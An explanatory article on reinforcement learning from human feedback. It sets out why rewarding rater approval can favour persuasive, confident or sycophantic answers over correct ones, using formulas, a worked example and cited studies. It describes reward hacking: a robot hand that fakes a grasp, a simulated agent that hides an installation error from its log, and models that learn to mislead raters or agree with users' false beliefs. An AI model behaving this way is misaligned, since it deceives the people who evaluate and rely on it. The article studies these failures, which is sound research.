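# Persuasive and verifying behaviour in language models trained on human feedback

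## How models are trained on human preferences, and what persuading and verifying mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In outline, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then shifts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and training on preferences has been a standard stage in making chat models since.

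RLHF suits goals, such as helpfulness, that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. It is also limited by how well those people can judge answers. If they cannot tell whether an answer is correct, training may favour answers that sound correct and present a single view over answers that express doubt or change in response to a good objection. Researchers have tested parts of this argument with very different experiments, and their results are easy to confuse, partly because "persuasive" has several meanings in the literature.

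### Collecting preferences

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers call all later training post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models in the example name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, then continues with an executive order, a gambling law and some calendar trivia, while Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

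Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for RLHF on chat models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples on about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting model that could at least follow instructions.

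The next step is to collect comparisons. In the simplest form, the starting model produces two answers to the same prompt, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A rater (the person whose judgement goes into training) reads both and chooses the better one. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two raters agreed on which answer in a pair was better 72.6% of the time.

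It matters who the raters are. Paid annotators follow instructions about which qualities to put first. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ordinary users get no such instructions. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one on whatever grounds they like.

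### Turning choices into scores

Even tens of thousands of choices are too few to steer a model through the whole of its training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for the rater. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared video clips one or two seconds long. To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which RLHF for language models then took over:

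P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by hand, and chose the average score of the contractors' own example answers.

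Training fits the reward model to the raters' recorded choices. For each pair of answers, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scored 1 point above the other, the error is 0.31. If it scored 1 point below, the error is 1.31. The training program then makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to reduce the average error across all the pairs. The calculation does not take into account the rater's reasons or whether the chosen answer was true, so correct answers earn higher scores only to the extent that raters tended to choose them.

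Raters also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random, no matter how much the scores differ. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models fitted to one group of raters predicted the choices of another. The models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for their own group. The 69.6% figure is not far below the rate at which the raters agreed with one another. The reward models had learned most of what the raters had in common, presumably including any shared mistakes.

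### Optimising the policy

In the last stage, the language model, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy, answers a new set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. People don't need to take part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

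A reward model is only a rough copy of its raters, and hard enough optimisation will find the places where the copy is wrong. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking: the measured reward goes up without the result that the reward was meant to measure. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Training then maximises the average, over the policy's own answers, of

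r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the policy produces that answer, and π_start(y | x) the probability that the starting model would have produced it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was costs 0.3 points of reward. The penalty limits the distance and takes no account of the direction, so a shift towards accuracy costs as much as an equally large shift towards flattery.

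Not every developer follows all of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a cheaper alternative to RLHF, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs. When training does use a judge, human involvement may be indirect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the judge in preference training as more often a small neural network than a human. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has a stage labelled RLHF that uses an existing reward model and collects no new human judgements.

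Current models also learn from other signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two of them alongside RLHF. One is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the result, for example against a known solution to a mathematics problem. The other is a form of AI feedback, in which a language model grades an answer against a written list of criteria and the grades add up to a reward. Human choices are still used too. Anthropic (2026), in its system card for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. Because training mixes these signals, if a model from 2026 argues better than a model from 2023, RLHF is only one of several possible causes.

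### Correct, approved and highly scored

When a developer wants correct answers, the closest thing they can collect in quantity is human approval, and the closest thing the policy can train on at scale is a prediction of that approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defined correctness, human approval and predicted approval separately and used each in two tasks, one on questions about long passages of text and one on programming.

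| Quantity | Questions about a passage | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Matches the choice of three to five people with no time limit | Passes all the unit tests, 34 on average |
| Human approval | An evaluator with three minutes is more than 50% confident in it | An evaluator with ten minutes is more than 50% confident in it |
| Training reward | Score from a model fitted to human evaluations or preferences | Passes the two simplest unit tests |

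Wen and colleagues based the reward for programs on only two tests to imitate their evaluators, who were students with experience of the programming language Python. In a pilot study, these evaluators tested each program with 2.4 simple cases on average. A policy trained on this reward therefore learns to write programs that a busy student would accept. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was close to the evaluators' correlation with one another, 0.63, and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and their verdicts, 0.49.

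The gap between approval and correctness has existed since the method was introduced. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the original research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers solved this without changing the reward, by drawing thick lines into the scene so that people could judge depth and check the grasp more easily.

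When raters can tell good work from bad, training a model to win their approval also makes it more correct. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from the imitation stage, but the comparison still gives us reason not to assume that training on preferences reduces accuracy.

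### Persuasive and verifying answers

The question "Who was president of the United States in January 2001?" contains a small trap. One answer might be, "George W. Bush. He had just won one of the closest elections in American history, and January 2001 marked the start of his eight years in the White House." This answer is confident and fluent, and the detail makes it sound informed, but it is wrong for most of that month.

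Another might read: "Two people held the office that month, Bill Clinton until noon on 20 January and George W. Bush from then on. You can check the time of the changeover in the Twentieth Amendment. I am not sure which date you mean; if you tell me, I can give you one name."

The Bush answer is persuasive because its features make the reader more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. The Clinton-and-Bush answer is verifying because it contains checks on its claims, statements of doubt and a way for the reader to test it. An answer can be both, since "persuasive" describes its effect on a reader and "verifying" describes its contents. Many readers would trust the second answer more because it cites the amendment. An answer can also be neither, such as a muddled guess with no source.

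Persuasion need not involve deception. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) treats persuasion as something that can be sound or unsound, and as an umbrella term that covers advising, educating and propaganda. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, divide the field into rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits it. A well-checked answer that changes someone's mind is rational persuasion, and there is nothing wrong with it.

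The overlap also means that the outward signs of verifying can persuade raters even when nothing has been checked. If a citation makes raters more likely to accept an answer, an invented citation will too, unless they look it up. A rater in a hurry may be unable to tell an answer whose claims were checked from one that only looks checked.

### Convincing errors, persuasive ability and persuasion attempts

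A convincing error is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues measure how common these errors are with the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. An answer can be a convincing error even if the model doesn't argue for it. For example, a program that fails on large inputs is a convincing error if a student checks it for ten minutes and accepts it.

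Persuasive ability is how far a model shifts people's opinions when instructed to do so. In a typical experiment, researchers ask participants for their view on an issue, have the model argue the other side, and then ask again. Many of these experiments concern matters of opinion, which have no answer key, so the results don't provide an error rate.

Measuring persuasion attempts means counting how often a model tries to change someone's mind in a given setting, whether or not it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) define an attempt as any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They instructed models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless facts to terrorist recruitment, in conversations with a second model playing a sceptical user. A third model then judged whether each message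 was an attempt. They chose not to measure success, reasoning that a message that fails with one listener may work on another, and that mass-produced persuasion can do harm even if it rarely succeeds.

People often use studies of one of these things as evidence for another, but the inference is weak. It can be weak even between tests that are all called persuasion tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of this kind on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation across the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

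Part of the disagreement arises because models differ in how often they argue as asked. In one test, the model has to argue for a false factual claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it, which lowered its score. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A low overall score could therefore mean that a model argues unpersuasively or that it often doesn't argue for the claim. The listener in this test was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the percentages don't measure how often people would be persuaded.

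If a model changes many people's opinions when asked to, it can argue persuasively. That doesn't show that raters approve its mistakes on factual questions, or that it starts persuading people who only asked for information. To show that training on human approval, as in RLHF, produces convincing errors, researchers need to know which answers were wrong.

### Changing an answer

The remaining terms describe how a model responds when a user pushes back. Updating is changing an answer because of new evidence or a sound argument. For example, a model updates if it says Bush was president in January 2001, then revises its answer when the user mentions that the inauguration was on the 20th. Caving is changing an answer because the user objects, without new evidence. A model caves if it says Clinton was president in the first week of that month, then switches to Bush because the user replies "No,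 I'm fairly sure it was Bush".

Sycophancy means fitting answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. It is broader than caving because it can also appear in a first answer, for instance when the question reveals which reply the user hopes for. Developers now routinely measure it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Responses that were excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which the company calls "wet blanket" responses, had become slightly more common.

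## Why a reward for approval could select for persuasion

Nobody has to want a persuasive model for RLHF to produce one. According to a common argument, rewarding approval may be enough. The argument has five premises:

1. Raters often cannot check an answer in the time they have.
2. Their approval then depends partly on whether the answer sounds confident, hangs together and keeps to a single line of argument.
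3. The reward model learns this dependence from their choices.
4. Optimisation increases whatever varies with reward.
5. Admitted doubts and concessions cost approval because raters can see them, while hidden errors cost nothing.

If all five premises hold, training pushes a model away from verifying answers and towards persuasive ones, even if the model has no intention to deceive. But each premise can fail separately, and each may hold for some tasks and not others.

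### Where the argument came from

In 2017, OpenAI wrote that the method works only as well as people's intuition about which behaviour looks correct, citing the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. The same post describes a success, in which another simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between video clips. Making those choices took a person less than an hour, and the backflip was more elegant than one produced by a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing. Anyone can see whether a backflip has worked, but it is hard to tell from a single camera whether a hand has grasped an object.

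Paul Christiano, who was first author on that research, later gave a broader warning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He gives the example of a voter called Bob. You can convince Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work, but you can't use trial and error to help him figure out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano's list of such contrasts begins with "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", which he credits to Wei Dai, and includes reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that can't, since it makes trial and error far more powerful.

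In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences first among RLHF's expected problems, and grants that some things look fine but are bad. He still defends having built RLHF, partly because researchers learn more about such failures from a working system than from arguments. He writes that most arguments that the approach must fail apply only to systems beyond human level, and that it isn't clear how far beyond.

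### Premise 1: raters often cannot check

People's ability to check an answer is limited by their access to information as well as by time. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT users rate answers with a thumbs up or down even though the model can read web pages they do not see. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models take on longer tasks and do much of the work in the background.

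Much of current training, though, uses verifiable rewards, so nobody needs to check answers by hand and the argument's first premise does not hold. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that these rewards apply only where good reference answers exist and are easy to compare against. That covers many problems in mathematics and programming, but leaves out most advice, most essays and most of the questions on which informed people disagree. The argument therefore applies to less of training than it did in 2022, but still to a large part of it.

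### Premise 2: approval then depends on how the answer sounds

If raters can't judge whether an answer is correct, they have to judge it on something else. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that they judge it on polish, preferring comprehensive and fluent answers and penalising those that admit uncertainty or say little. In the essay's opening example, someone asks a model when a package will arrive. The model has no access to shipping records, but it replies that the package should come within three to five business days.

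DeVilling borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, is indifferent to it. DeVilling applies the term "bullshitter" to models trained with RLHF, arguing that the reward measures fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth.

A preference for one-sided answers could have a similar explanation. Raising a counterargument gives the rater a reason to doubt the answer. A rater who can't judge how strong the counterargument is may notice only that the answer sounds less decisive.

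The essay reports no new measurements of raters, and its central claim is too strong. Truth affects the reward whenever raters catch some errors, and InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 suggests they do. Researchers have to measure how much weight raters give to confidence, and they have done so.

Raters can also have a good reason to favour confidence. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, a rater with three minutes does better by trusting confidence than by choosing at random, and training on those choices rewards correctness indirectly. This holds only while confidence still predicts correctness, and a policy can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate. In DeVilling's example, a model is 70% sure of its answer to each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its internal confidence is accurate. But it states all 50 answers in the same flat way,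 so the reader can't tell that 15 are wrong. DeVilling's remedy is to train raters to penalise unjustified assertions and reward appropriate doubt. If that worked, the second premise would be false.

### Premise 3: the reward model learns the dependence

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in raters' choices reaches the reward model. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that raters choose it to the chance that they don't. Their measure of bias is the average of these log-odds over all pairs.

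With unlimited data, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting answers by exactly this amount. The proof uses nothing specific to agreement, so it also applies to confident and hedged answers. If the formula describes raters only approximately, the result still holds when the bias is large enough compared with the error.

However, a few errors that nearly every rater catches can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreeing answers. This is because log-odds give great weight to one-sided results. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with ten corrections. It wins 60% of the time against nine of them and 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

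Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Because the researchers told the model which kind of answer to write, these percentages don't measure how often a policy would produce such answers unprompted.

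They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the misconception. If they are right, feedback from ordinary users would produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators. They did not test this.

A developer can adjust the reward model's scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, analyse the practice of training several reward models and lowering the score of any answer on which they disagree. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is μ − σ²/(2β). When β is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, the adjusted reward is 0.45 points below the mean.

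Deducting reward where reward models disagree helps against mistakes that one model makes and others don't. It helps much less against a preference the raters share, because every reward model fitted to their choices will learn it, so the models will agree and little will be deducted. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the shared bias directly, with a penalty on agreeing with the user that is just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. To use it, a developer has to know on which prompts the user is wrong, and needs a way to detect agreement that the policy can't learn to fool.

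### Premise 4: optimisation increases whatever varies with reward

If training perfectly maximised the average reward minus the KL penalty, the result would be

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, for any policy π, the quantity to be maximised equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π*.

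Each answer's probability is thus its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Now take any feature of an answer and call it g. It could be 1 if the answer sounds confident and 0 if it does not. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that

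d/dλ (average of g) = Cov(g, r)

where the average and the covariance are both over the answers of the policy that is optimal at that λ. To get there, write the average of g as a fraction, with the sum of π_start · g · exp(λr) on top and Z below. Differentiating the fraction gives the average of g times r, minus the average of g times the average of r, which is the definition of covariance.

If a share p of answers have a feature and the rest lack it, the covariance between the feature and reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between the two groups. This covariance doesn't depend on why the feature goes with reward. If confident answers score higher, optimisation makes the policy more confident, whether they score higher because they are usually right or because raters like the tone.

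The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the starting policy always or never shows the feature, so optimisation has no sycophancy to amplify on a question where a model gives the same correct answer whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues checked the predicted direction by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers made the selected ones more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

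If optimisation increases everything that varies with reward, it also increases correctness, as long as judges prefer correct answers on the whole. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation of the same select-the-best procedure. A judge whose scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2% of the improvement of a perfect judge, even when choosing among 4,096 candidates. This suggests that a mediocre rater slows progress but doesn't reverse it.

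The formula behind that result assumes that average quality rises in proportion to the score, however high the score. This assumption can fail for the highest-scoring answers, whose probability optimisation raises most. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while wrong answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that is so convincing it scores 5. The average wrong answer scores 0.05, far below the correct ones. At β = 1, optimisation slightly reduces the share of wrong answers. At β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 30, because the rare convincing errors now outweigh everything else.

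A reward can improve a policy under light optimisation but damage it under heavier optimisation. Gao and colleagues observed this pattern in 2023, in experiments that *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites as its main evidence that reward models fail when optimised hard enough. The score they optimised kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the truth, rose at first and then fell.

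### Premise 5: doubts are visible and hidden errors are free

A rater can see a stated doubt and mark the answer down for it, but an error affects the score only if the rater finds it. Lang and colleagues proved a general result about this asymmetry for raters who see only part of what happened.

In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and the rater sees a limited record of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably took place and tends to prefer whichever record suggests the better outcome. Standard RLHF ignores the missing information, and so it trains the policy to do what *looks* best to the rater. Write J for the true average value of a policy's behaviour and J_obs for its apparent value. Then

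J_obs = J + E_over − E_under

where E_over is the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and E_under the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

If a policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E_over minus E_under must be higher. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less and the agent has given up real value to achieve this, which they call overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same record. DPO has the same problem, because removing the separate reward model doesn't let raters see anything more.

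Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software. If one package, CUDA, fails to install, it prints an error message, which the agent can redirect away from the log. A rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they rate a hidden failure above a reported one, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

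The fifth premise therefore depends on the rater trusting a silent agent, and a suspicious rater can reverse it. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the log records only errors by default, so a successful installation leaves no trace. If the rater suspects that a silent agent has skipped the job, the agent gains by producing a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read, which is called overjustification. By analogy, raters who distrust bare assertions could reward a language model for showing its checks and admitting its doubts, though they would be rewarding the display, which may be padding. Lang and colleagues add that a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly from that, would not be misled on average, but they regard such a rater as unrealistic.

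Lang and colleagues also tested whether a training program can account for what raters can't see, using four small simulated settings in which the program was given the rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The adjusted version found it in three, although they attributed one of these to luck. In the remaining setting, a successful installation left the same record whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the rater valued the difference. The simulations, which had only a handful of possible actions, confirm that the incentive exists but don't show how often a language model trained on real raters responds to it.

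### A worked example

Suppose a rater compares answer A, which is wrong but confident, with answer B, which is right but hedged. The rater finds A's error with probability d and then picks B. Otherwise, the rater picks A 70% of the time because it sounds more confident. A therefore wins with probability 0.7 × (1 − d), and B wins more than half the comparisons only if d exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

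Let the starting policy give A 20% of the time, and set β to 0.1. At d = 0.1, A wins 63% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits the raters perfectly scores A higher by log(0.63 / 0.37), which is 0.53. Optimisation multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.53 / 0.1), or about 205. They start at 1 to 4 and end at about 51 to 1, which means that the policy gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. The same calculation for other values of d gives:

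| Chance of finding the error (d) | Chance that the rater picks A | Score of A minus score of B | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.53 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 40% |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 42% | −0.32 | 1% |

The raters' preference for confidence, the starting policy and the strength of optimisation are the same in every row. Only how often raters find the error changes, and this determines whether training nearly eliminates the wrong answer or makes it nearly universal. Even at d = 0.4, when raters miss the error more often than they find it, the trained policy gives the correct answer 99% of the time.

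The detection rate needed for B to win depends on how strongly raters prefer confident answers. If raters who miss the error pick the confident answer with probability q, then d, the chance that a rater catches the error, must exceed 1 − 1/(2q). This threshold is 17% when q is 0.6 and 44% when q is 0.9. If raters prefer hedged answers, with q below 0.5, B wins even when nobody checks. The strength of optimisation changes how far the policy moves, but not the direction. With d = 0.1 and β = 1, for example, the share of A rises only from 20% to 30%.

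The example understates the problem in one respect, because it contains only one error. Suppose two wrong answers replace A, each with a starting probability of 10%. Raters find the error in one 60% of the time and in the other 10% of the time. The average is 35%, which is above the threshold, so a developer who knew only that figure would expect training to favour B. But if each answer's score reflects how often raters prefer it to B, then at β = 0.1 the policy almost never gives the answer with the obvious error and gives the one with the subtle error about 96% of the time.

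To predict which way training will push a policy, a developer would therefore need to know how often raters catch the errors the *trained* policy makes. Those errors may be much harder to spot than the ones it made before training. The robot hand had learned such an error, and the lines the researchers drew into the scene made raters more likely to catch it.

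## What human raters and reward models prefer

The worked example assumed that raters who missed an error picked the confident answer 70% of the time. Since 2023, researchers have measured actual preferences in the comparisons that developers train on, in reward model scores and in experiments with users. They have found a preference for answers that agree with the user and against answers that express doubt, but much less evidence that people prefer one-sided answers.

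### Expressed certainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a publicly available reward model scores differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, answers with added certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") 0.82, and hedged answers ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") −1.86. Compared with a plain answer, adding certainty lowered the average score by about 3 points and hedging lowered it by nearly 6.

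Zhou and colleagues looked for the same expressions of certainty and doubt in the four datasets of compared answers used to train the reward model. Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with added certainty. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with added certainty.

Another of their experiments suggests why expressing confidence earns no extra reward. They showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with added certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Readers apparently take plain statements as confident already, so a policy can get the full reward for confidence by never mentioning how sure it is.

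The raters only mildly disliked hedging. They chose the plain text in about 52% to 55% of such pairs, depending on how one reads "9% less often". A reward model that matched this preference would score plain text 0.1 to 0.2 points higher, whereas a gap of 5.89 predicts that raters choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital city and very little of a long one. But it suggests that a reward model may exaggerate its raters' bias as well as copy it, a possibility the third premise leaves out.

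Models changed in the direction these scores would predict. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and the version trained on examples hedged more often than they expressed certainty, but the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's pretrained and chat versions differed in the same way.

Raters who mark down hedged answers may be responding to accuracy, so these results don't prove that they were judging tone. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and say how sure they were, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. To separate the effects of tone and accuracy, researchers have to change the tone themselves and check the facts independently.

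Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error. The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers', which gives a generous estimate of the share of errors the crowdworkers caught.

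| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in exactly the wrong order, finding the fewest in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. There were only about 60 answers per instruction, so the individual rates are imprecise, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

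If the pattern holds, the worked example was too favourable to RLHF, because it assumed that tone doesn't affect the chance of finding an error. In these data, a confident tone makes errors harder to find, and only the cautious answers have a detection rate above the 29% that the correct answer needed to win.

Overall quality ratings followed the same lopsided pattern as the reward scores. Authoritative answers were rated slightly higher than answers written without any instruction about tone, and cautious answers were rated lowest. Part of the penalty for cautious answers probably came from refusals rather than expressions of doubt. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of answers that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault.

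Too much confidence can also put people off. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot* describes an experiment with 24 people, who generally found confident answers more credible. But some became sceptical when the chatbot sounded very sure without supporting its claims, and some found the uncertain answers more honest.

### Agreement with the user

Raters also favour answers that share the user's opinion, though the effect in training data is modest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful models. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater chose an answer, with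 the other features held equal.

No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. Using these features alone, the regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

The researchers then tested whether people and reward models prefer replies that agree with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a reply that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually preferred the correction,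 but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and they also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a reply that agreed with one did not flatter them. When they chose such a reply, it had convinced them, or at least they could not tell, without internet access, that it was wrong. The result is therefore as much about convincing errors as about sycophancy, and it does not show how people choose when the false belief is their own.

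Sharma and colleagues also asked what happens when training optimises for such a reward model. First they drew up to 32 answers from a model and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. They then followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. During this training, however, it became more likely to go along with the wrong poet, and to praise an argument more because the user liked it.

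The same reward model therefore reduced the behaviour in one procedure and increased it in the other. Sharma and colleagues left the difference for later work. The covariance result that Shapira and colleagues proved in 2026 may explain it, because the direction of the effect depends on which answers the starting policy gives to which prompts, and the two procedures used different starting models and prompts. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that stage cannot be the only source of its sycophancy.

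These tests used models and preference data from 2023 or earlier. More recent measurements of reward models by Shapira and colleagues show the same bias on many prompts. In December 2025, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues objected in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of sycophancy did not evaluate how people perceive it. Several large experiments published in 2026 do evaluate people's perceptions.

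The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), began by measuring how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average, and The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

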